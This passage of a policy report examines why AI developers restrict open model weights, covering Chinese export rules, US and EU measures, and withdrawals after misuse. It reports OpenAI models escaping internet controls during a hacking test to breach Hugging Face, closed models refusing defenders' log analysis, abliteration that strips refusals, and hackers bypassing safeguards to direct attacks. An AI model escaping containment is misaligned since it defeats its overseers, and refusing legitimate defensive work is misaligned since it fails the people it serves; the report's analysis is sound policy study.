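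The ministry's explanation supports a different reading, in which the rules mainly stop companies from selling or moving valuable technology abroad and give open release a protected route. The special treatment of open-sourcing is hard to explain if the ministry's main aim was to end it. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the list will not impede international exchange, though analysts in a state newspaper could be expected to say so. But Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, also says that in most cases an export control is not a ban, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

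The releases since October fit this second reading better. Officials have had at least two chances to stop a model above the size limit, and both developers went ahead. But that evidence covers only a few weeks under an interim rule that requires registration, so it can't show how the ministry will use its power to issue licences.

Trade policy makes the long-term outlook less certain. China and the United States had recently agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods and to start talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the proposal showed how fragile the truce was and that Washington might soon retaliate. 荣 describes the list as a bargaining chip in international negotiations over AI. Beijing could then tighten or relax its treatment of open models in response to American decisions, even if the models were no more dangerous than before.

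For now, the rules are a weak explanation for any Chinese developer's decision to stop publishing weights. They would be a stronger one if the ministry refused a licence for an open release, or if several developers with different business models withheld models above the limits at the same time. Delays of more than a few weeks would be harder to interpret, since developers also delay releases to sell access first.

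## Pressure from governments in the United States and Europe

By early December 2026, no Western government required a licence to publish a model's weights. American officials had considered restricting Chinese open-weight models that summer, weeks after making Anthropic switch off two closed models. The European Union imposes duties on developers of the largest models, open or closed, and Meta and several Chinese companies have refused to license some of their models to Europeans. These measures have delayed some models and kept others out of Europe, but it is hard to find a case where they made a developer withhold the weights of its flagship model.

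### American policy before 2026

In October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the risks of publishing model weights. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to keep collecting evidence of risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed, but not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems" (NTIA, 2024). The strongest open-weight model at the time was Llama 3.1 405B, which was a week old, so the advice did not cover anything like the models of 2026.

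The first American controls on model weights came six months later and covered only closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced them in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), as part of a rule about AI chips. A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to most countries if training the model had taken at least 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the controls did not apply to weights anyone could freely download. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, since a foreign government could download the better model.

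A developer could have escaped the controls by releasing its weights publicly. China's draft rules, by contrast, slightly favour closed services.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration told agencies to encourage open-weight models, which it thought could become the standard for businesses and researchers around the world. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release.

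### The order that switched off two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

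Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

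The Commerce Department withdrew its order restricting Anthropic's advanced AI models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls. In June, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. President Trump also signed an executive order inviting developers to give officials access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

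The US government showed that it could stop a closed service by letter within a day, without a new law, and allow it again within three weeks. The same letter would have achieved much less against an open-weight model, because people would already have had copies. A government worried about an open model has to act before release, when outsiders have had the least time to test it.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department could forbid a first release of weights. American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public, but weights are not public before their first release. A developer might also argue that publishing weights is protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though a judge might see weights differently because no person writes them.

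### The July debate over Chinese models

Kimi K3 led to the next dispute, which was over open weights. Around 20 July, four days after Moonshot unveiled the model, news outlets reported that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

In public, officials complained mostly about copying. In April, the White House had accused China of stealing AI secrets on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency saw Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that did it or put them on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. "Open source is not open season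 on American IP," he wrote (quoted in The Express Tribune, 2026). Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance.

The US government could have carried out that threat without stopping downloads. Being on the Entity List makes it harder for a company to buy chips, but does not forbid anyone to publish or use a model. The government had added Z.ai to the list in January 2025 over alleged help to China's military, and Z.ai has since published the weights of several flagship models.

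A ban on American companies using Chinese models would have hurt Moonshot more, because it was about to negotiate for a share of American hosting companies' income. But the ban could not have forced Moonshot, a Beijing company, to withhold its weights from the rest of the world. Some advocates of open models were more worried about treating distillation as theft, which they told Axios could in practice restrict open models in general, including those developed without distillation (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

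### Who signed the open letter

Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July 2026. They argued that open weights spread access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. They admitted that nobody can take weights back after a release, but thought defenders needed models as capable as those attackers use. They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address unlawful copying through targeted rules.

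OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined the first signatories over the weekend, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

OpenAI signed even though Axios had reported, two days before the letter appeared, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Techdirt (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Google reconsidered because coverage had come to focus on their absence. Signing also required little of them, since the letter calls on the government to leave open models alone and does not oblige anyone to release one. Meta signed on the first day, two weeks after it had opened an API for its closed Muse Spark 1.1.

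Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's position usually depends on how it makes money. Chip sellers such as Nvidia favour open weights, while sellers of closed models are more doubtful. The article also describes an incident that helped the signatories' case, in which Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of an attack on its own systems. Commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so the company used open models it could run itself.

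The administration did not adopt a ban. By mid-October it had also not put any developer of Chinese open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### Anthropic's case for testing every capable model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the criticism in a post Anthropic published in late July. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

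Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government, above all China's, would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. To prevent this, he proposed tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He also worried that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, so he wanted mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He added that the testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree to it.

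Techdirt objected that mandatory tests can become paperwork that only the largest companies can afford, which would protect Anthropic from competition. It also argued that a crackdown on distillation would not improve safety, because a test would catch a dangerous capability wherever it came from. That objection partly misses Amodei's point, since he proposed the crackdown mainly to slow China down. Still, chip controls and limits on distillation would weaken the companies that make most of the best open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's stance defensible in principle but notes the company's commercial position.

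A harder problem for open models is that the result could depend on what the testers examine. If a law required every model to stay below a level like Meta's High rating, Muse Spark might pass as a hosted service but would probably fail if testers examined its weights after hostile fine-tuning. The model would then lack the safeguards Meta relied on.

Such a law would formally apply equally to open and closed models, but it would stop many open releases. Testing a downloadable model only with its safeguards on would be easier on developers but would not measure what attackers can do with the files. Amodei wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and mentioned research on training methods that might make them safer. Until such methods work well, a strict test would force the developer of a strong model to remove the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private.

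### State laws and the September accord

Congress has not passed a law requiring such tests. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Both laws apply to open and closed models, and neither prohibits publishing weights.

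An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was a greater threat to open releases. Its first version would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely, which is impossible once others have downloaded it. Legislators later limited that duty to copies under the developer's control, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Massachusetts has considered two versions of a frontier safety bill. Axios reported in July that Anthropic backed one that required independent testing every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker one without those provisions. Repeated testing would be less useful for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't recall weights it has released.

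The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is voluntary. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Meta, had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. These risk-management steps leave a company free to publish weights.

| American measure | Status in early December 2026 | Consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|
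| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Abandoned before companies had to comply | Exempted published weights |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Policy without legal force | Encourages open models |
| Order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | None, since both models were closed |
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Discussed, not adopted | Would have limited their use in the United States |
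| Mandatory testing before release | Proposed | Could stop releases if testers fine-tune the models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires reports, allows publication |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Requires reports, allows publication |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | No ban on publication |

### Sanctions in October and chip limits in November

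On 19 October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology, including other companies' services built with it. Farrell (2026) reports in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* that officials feared the transfer of sensitive data to China. The order takes some customers away from DeepSeek but does not limit what the company may publish.

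In the other step, the US government sanctioned five entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as a start-up Ding founded, the investment firm MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a related partnership. The sanctions had little to do with open models, and none of the five is known for releasing models. China's commerce ministry condemned both steps and urged Washington to use the two countries' AI talks instead, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

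A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may matter more. It restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad by requiring licences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Better defences against distillation at American companies had already helped delay the release, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

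These are delays in building models rather than decisions to withhold finished ones. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Over time, the rule could make companies more or less open. A company without enough chips to serve its customers gains from letting others host its model, as Moonshot did in July. But if it can train only one flagship model a year, it has more reason to earn as much as possible from each.

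### What the EU's AI Act asks of open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model.

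The European Commission interpreted this strictly in its guidelines of July 2025. A model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for some purposes. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would therefore probably not qualify, because their licences include revenue thresholds.

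For the largest models, the licence hardly matters. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, and the exemption does not apply to such models. Llama 3.1 405B was well above the line. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and by the usual rule of thumb that makes

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

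The roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP estimated above for Qwen3.8-Max is twice the European threshold but only a fifth of China's proposed one.

The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is not especially risky. It must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and test it, including with simulated attacks. These duties are harder to fulfil once other people have copies of the model, but none of them forbids open release. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

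These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's timetable gives the Commission power to enforce the rules from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers did not visibly retreat from open weights after the start date. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days later, and Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 that December. The enforcement powers are too recent for these examples to show their effect.

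### The Llama models that Meta kept from Europeans

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal (image and text) Llama models in the EU, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The dispute was about privacy law. Meta wanted to train models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, but had paused the plan in June at the request of Ireland's data protection authority.

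Meta's other releases support the view that the issue was privacy rather than the AI Act. That same month it gave Europeans the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, although the model was far above the Act's threshold. The first models it withheld, Llama 3.2 11B and 90B, were much smaller but could process images. But Meta planned to offer multimodal models in Britain, where privacy law was nearly the same, so the wording of the law cannot be the whole explanation. Meta may have trusted British regulators more.

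Meta may also have denied Europeans a model to put pressure on Brussels, by showing what Europe could lose without clearer rules on training data. A week before it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, Meta and other companies published an open letter warning that Europe would fall behind without such rules.

The Llama 3.2 licence gave no rights in the multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there, but Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. The exclusion became more serious with Llama 4 in April 2025, because both published versions could read images, so Europeans had no licence to Meta's newest flagship. In May 2025 Meta began training on European users' public posts, which removed much of its original complaint.

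Chinese companies have written similar exclusions into their licences. Several licences for Tencent's Hunyuan models leave out the EU, Britain and South Korea, and Huawei's licence for its openPangu models prohibits use in the EU. MiniMax excluded a larger area, including the United States, from the licence for H3.

The European Commission's guidelines give foreign developers a reason to exclude the EU when they release a model. If a developer clearly does so and another company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines and takes on the legal duties. The original developer can keep the weights online for everyone else.

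American policy may be making Europeans keener on open weights, because Washington cannot switch off a model that runs on a European company's own machines. After the June order against Anthropic, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over services like Anthropic's a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

### Whether a Western rule has caused a closure

No American or European rule is known to have made a developer withhold its flagship model's weights. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights four years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights from everyone in April 2026, two months before the order against Anthropic, while American policy still encouraged open releases. If European law had been the obstacle, Meta could have excluded Europeans again and published the weights elsewhere.

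Alibaba is a less certain case. American agencies had named it among the companies that distil American models, according to KEYT, and it launched the closed Qwen4-Max in November under the threat of sanctions. But the accusation concerns how a company trained its model, so withholding the weights would do little to answer it. Moonshot faced the same threat and still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

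Private government requests are harder to rule out as a trigger. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when officials asked, and outsiders know this partly because Altman complained in public. Officials could also ask a developer to withhold weights, and if the company agreed quietly, its decision would look much like a commercial one.

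## Models withdrawn after misuse, complaints or mistakes

Between 2022 and 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Runway and Google each took a model or service offline after misuse, complaints or an internal mistake. None is known to have stopped releasing weights as a result. In 2026, attackers used open-weight models against real organisations, and most of the developers of those models later published stronger ones.

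| Model and date | What went wrong | What the developer removed | What stayed available | What the developer did later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, Meta, November 2022 | Complaints about false and racist text | The public demo | The weights, on Meta's own account | Gave LLaMA to researchers, then Llama 2 to almost anyone |
| WizardLM-2, Microsoft, April 2024 | The team skipped a required test | The weights | Copies that users had re-uploaded | Kept releasing other open-weight models |
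| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway, August 2024 | Criticism over child abuse images; Runway cited lack of maintenance | The weights | Mirrors on the same site | Kept its video models closed, as it had before |
| VibeVoice, Microsoft, September 2025 | Misuse that Microsoft did not describe | The code for generating speech | The smaller model's weights and a community backup | Released new open voice models within three months |
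| Gemma 3, Google, October 2025 | A senator's complaint about false accusations | Access through the AI Studio website | The weights and the API | Released Gemma 4 under a freer licence |

### Taking down a service but not the weights

Meta launched Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, on 15 November 2022. It shut the public demo three days later, amid reports of racist and incorrect answers, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. Researchers complained to Vice that searches such as "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automatic filters. In a notice copied into a Lean community (2022) discussion archive, Meta described the demo as "paused" and said researchers could still get the models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Meta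 AI (2022) published five sizes of Galactica, with up to 120 billion parameters, and the files were still on its Hugging Face account in July 2026.

The Galactica episode may have made Meta more careful for a while. Anyone could download Galactica, but three months after its demo closed, Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied. LLaMA then leaked, and eight months after the demo closed, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone.

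On 31 October 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, after Gemma generated a false rape allegation involving Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model made up an allegation and linked to news articles that did not exist. According to VentureBeat, Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, and that the company had "never intended this to be a consumer tool". Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

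In her first letter, Senator Marsha Blackburn told Google to shut Gemma down "until you can control it". Three weeks after the removal, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by her office, objected that the removal had not contained the model, because people had downloaded it more than 200 million times and built it into hundreds of applications. She was right about that. The removal made the public less likely to come across Gemma by accident, but it left every copy of the model unchanged.

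Google did not become more restrictive afterwards. It released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 (Seroter, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, 2026) and dropped the use restrictions in its older licence. By then, Gemma had been downloaded more than 400 million times, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). The AI Track's *Google Launches Gemma 4 Open Models and Switches to Apache 2.0* reports that the new models were even available in AI Studio.

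### Withdrawing the files

A Microsoft research team in Beijing announced WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024. *Introducing WizardLM-2* called the largest version the best open model in the team's own tests. The team released two of the three sizes, with the third to follow, but Microsoft removed the weights within hours. According to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a test for toxic output and promised to run the test and release the model again. The team apparently never re-released it.

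Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 to enforce an existing rule. Its Deployment Safety Board already had to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which quotes The Information. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of Microsoft's attitude to open weights, and about a week later the company published the weights of Phi-3-mini, a small language model. If the team had remembered the safety test, Microsoft could have held WizardLM-2 back before its weights spread. By the time it withdrew the model, several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

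Runway's stated reason for removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 is harder to accept without question. The New York company published this version of the image generator in 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's database of web images, on which the model was trained, contained links to sexual images of children. The Stanford researchers also called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit images. LAION took the database offline, deleted more than 2,000 links and published a cleaned version in August 2024. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, then called for the withdrawal of models trained on the old data.

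Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing suggests that outside pressure decided at least the date. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised the same suspicion.

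Runway had been selling closed video models since 2023, so the removal can't be why it kept its video models closed afterwards. Stability AI, which had funded Stable Diffusion 1.5 and faced the same criticism, published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 less than two months after the removal.

Runway's deletion of the model from Hugging Face did not make it hard to find. On the same site, ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers what the uploader calls an archival copy, and flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* provides a mirror of Runway's old page.

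VibeVoice is the clearest case of misuse. Microsoft released this speech generator, which could produce 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced in *VibeVoice* (2025) that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code. Microsoft gave no examples, though it lists impersonation and fraud among the model's risks. Users had made a backup the day before the notice.

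Microsoft's removal was also incomplete. The weights of *VibeVoice-1.5B* were still on its Hugging Face account in August 2026, although a larger speech generator with 7 billion parameters no longer appears in its list of VibeVoice models.

Microsoft then changed how it released such models. In December 2025 it published VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller speech generator with a fixed set of voices, stored in a format that made it hard for users to substitute a recording of someone else. Microsoft (2025) said it chose this format to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to speed up responses, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. In January 2026 it released a speech recognition model, which is of little use for impersonation because it turns recordings into text.

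### Why copies outlast a withdrawal

Deleting a model's weights removes only one copy, whereas closing a service ends access to it. People who share models routinely make more copies, mostly compressed versions that run on home computers, and these remain after the original is deleted.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted language models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, along with copies of those models. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort the results. They found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of the 192 models from one popular account, huihui-ai, or more than nine each. Many models were also on Ollama, a separate service that lets users install a model with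 a single command.

More than a thousand accounts made uncensored models, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. By acting against a few accounts, a hosting site could make uncensored models much less convenient to get, though it could not remove copies on people's own machines.

Image models spread in a similar way. *Monet* (2026) examined image generators tailored for harmful services and found that about 41% had spread because one hosting site automatically mirrored another. The site CivArchive collects models from other sites, so its copy can remain after the original is deleted.

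The nearest 2026 equivalent of these withdrawals came from a model host, Hugging Face. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that an uploader called Audnai had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliterating a model means finding and suppressing the part of its internal workings that makes it refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Audnai was also advertising an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro within a week of Moonshot publishing the weights. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed.

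### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-known AI security incident of the summer of 2026 involved closed models but helped the case for open ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets, then stole passwords and access keys and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

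Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading closed models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

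At that point nobody outside OpenAI knew where the attack had come from. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried it out, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). During an internal hacking test, the models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. In its technical report, OpenAI promised stronger network isolation, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and a better process for handling incidents.

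Commentators drew different lessons from the refusals. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese ones performed without trouble. That is an argument for looser safeguards on closed models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) used the case to defend open weights, arguing that safeguards can weaken security when they stop defenders from working. Hugging Face wrote more cautiously that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

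The incident shows that defenders benefit from having a capable model they control. Closed developers could prevent the refusals by registering trusted responders in advance, but the responders would still have to send sensitive logs to another company. The incident is weaker evidence that developers should keep publishing ever stronger weights. GLM-5.2 was already public and was capable enough, and Hugging Face could have kept using it even if Z.ai had closed its next model. The fact that closed models carried out the attack also doesn't show that open ones are safer.

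### Attacks that used open-weight models

Three weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

Security firms soon documented actual attacks. On 30 July Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker using the names knaithe and KnYuan who directed DeepSeek's model through Telegram. The model looked for targets, found their weaknesses, obtained attack tools and started attacks without further help, but the hacker carried out the successful break-ins by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* adds that the hacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models.

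Deepwatch, another security company, attributed a separate campaign to suspected Chinese state hackers, who used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to study their targets and to rewrite attack code when the first attempt failed. In August the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that state-linked Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI for routine work. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups used, but DeepSeek was popular, according to OODA Loop. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists these attacks as an incident that has already caused harm.

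These findings come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and TeamT5's figure doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. It is also uncertain how much the attackers needed published weights, because DeepSeek sells API access too. CybersecAsia reports that one of the groups TeamT5 tracked broke into a Taiwanese technology company, then posed as security engineers to use Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on closed models.

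Developers of the models that knaithe had set up mostly kept releasing weights. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 four weeks after Unit 42's report, Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and MiniMax released those of M4 by early December. Alibaba released the weights of a Max model for the first time about two weeks after the report, but kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was among the downloadable models that Moonshot used for comparison in October. If the attacks had been a strong reason to close, DeepSeek should have reacted first, because hackers used its models most.

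The attacks may have made developers more careful. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 to run extra tests, and Moonshot filtered hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's later training. But both companies cited measurements of their own models as the reason, not a particular attack.

### How far the record can be trusted

None of the five withdrawals is known to have permanently ended a developer's open releases. After withdrawing VibeVoice, its developer visibly changed how it released similar models. Galactica's withdrawal might count as leading to a temporary change if it influenced the restrictions on the first LLaMA.

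Five cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if 45% of incidents led the developer to stop releasing weights openly, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that five in a row did not (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the cases are typical and independent, but two of them involve Microsoft and so may not be independent.

These five withdrawals are probably not typical. None of the models was its developer's main product at the time, so the developer lost little by taking it down and the rest of its business was unchanged. The harm was also limited or hard to trace. Nobody has yet linked a disaster with many victims to one developer's published weights, so we can't tell from these cases how a company would respond to such a disaster.

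Developers may never hear about much of the misuse of their models. A company that hosts its own model can search its records for attacks, but according to WYSU (2026), the makers of open-weight models "have no idea how they're being used". They depend on outside investigators, who often can't identify which model was used.

Counting withdrawals misses models that nobody outside the company ever saw, and these may be the most important omission. A developer alarmed by someone else's scandal can quietly keep its next model private.

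## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Commercial interest explains more of the restrictions than any other trigger, and it explains all three closures examined so far (GPT-3, Muse Spark and Qwen4-Max). Dangerous capability has mostly led developers to wait or take precautions before publishing. But companies under similar commercial pressure have made opposite choices, and Alibaba both released and withheld weights within about three months. Explaining these choices by revenue therefore requires showing when closing a model is more profitable than releasing it.

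### Fifteen restrictions side by side

The table covers the main cases where a developer made weights or code harder to get. It leaves out Galactica and Gemma 3, because their developers took down a service and left the weights online.

| Developer and model | Date | Restriction | Stated reason | What changed just before | Likely trigger | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | February 2019 | Staged release | Possible misuse | The model wrote convincing text | Dangerous capability | Full weights in November 2019 |
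| OpenAI, GPT-3 | June 2020 | Closure | Revenue, size, misuse | Investment from Microsoft | Revenue | Partial, with gpt-oss in 2025 |
| Microsoft, WizardLM-2 | April 2024 | Withdrawal | Missed toxicity test | The team noticed its mistake | Incident | None |
| Google DeepMind, AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | No code or weights | Business of Isomorphic Labs | Deals with two drug companies | Revenue | Weights for academics in November 2024 |
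| Mistral, Codestral | May 2024 | Research licence | Balance between openness and growth | First closed flagship | Revenue | More use of Apache 2.0 from 2025 |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3 | June 2024 | Tighter licence | Balance between openness and competitiveness | Heavy losses | Revenue | Looser terms in July 2024 |
| Meta, image-reading Llama models | July 2024 | Exclusion of the EU | Unpredictable regulation | Irish request to pause training on users' posts | State pressure | None by Llama 4 |
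| Runway, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | August 2024 | Withdrawal | End of maintenance | Criticism over child abuse images | Incident | None |
| Microsoft, VibeVoice | September 2025 | Withdrawal of code | Misuse | Misuse within days of release | Incident | Partial, with a fixed-voice model |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Largest model withheld | No clear reason | Little, since earlier Max models were closed | Revenue | Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 |
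| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closure | Biological risk, cited in June | Llama 4's failure, plans for an API | Revenue, with danger contributing | Version 1.2 in October, after a stronger closed model |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Revenue gate for hosts | None in the licence | More demand than it could serve | Revenue | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Two-week delay | Hacking ability | Hacking scores rose unexpectedly fast | Dangerous capability | Weights on 28 August |
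| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Removal of hacking material | Not extending the frontier of hacking | Its own tests, Chinese export proposal | Dangerous capability | None |
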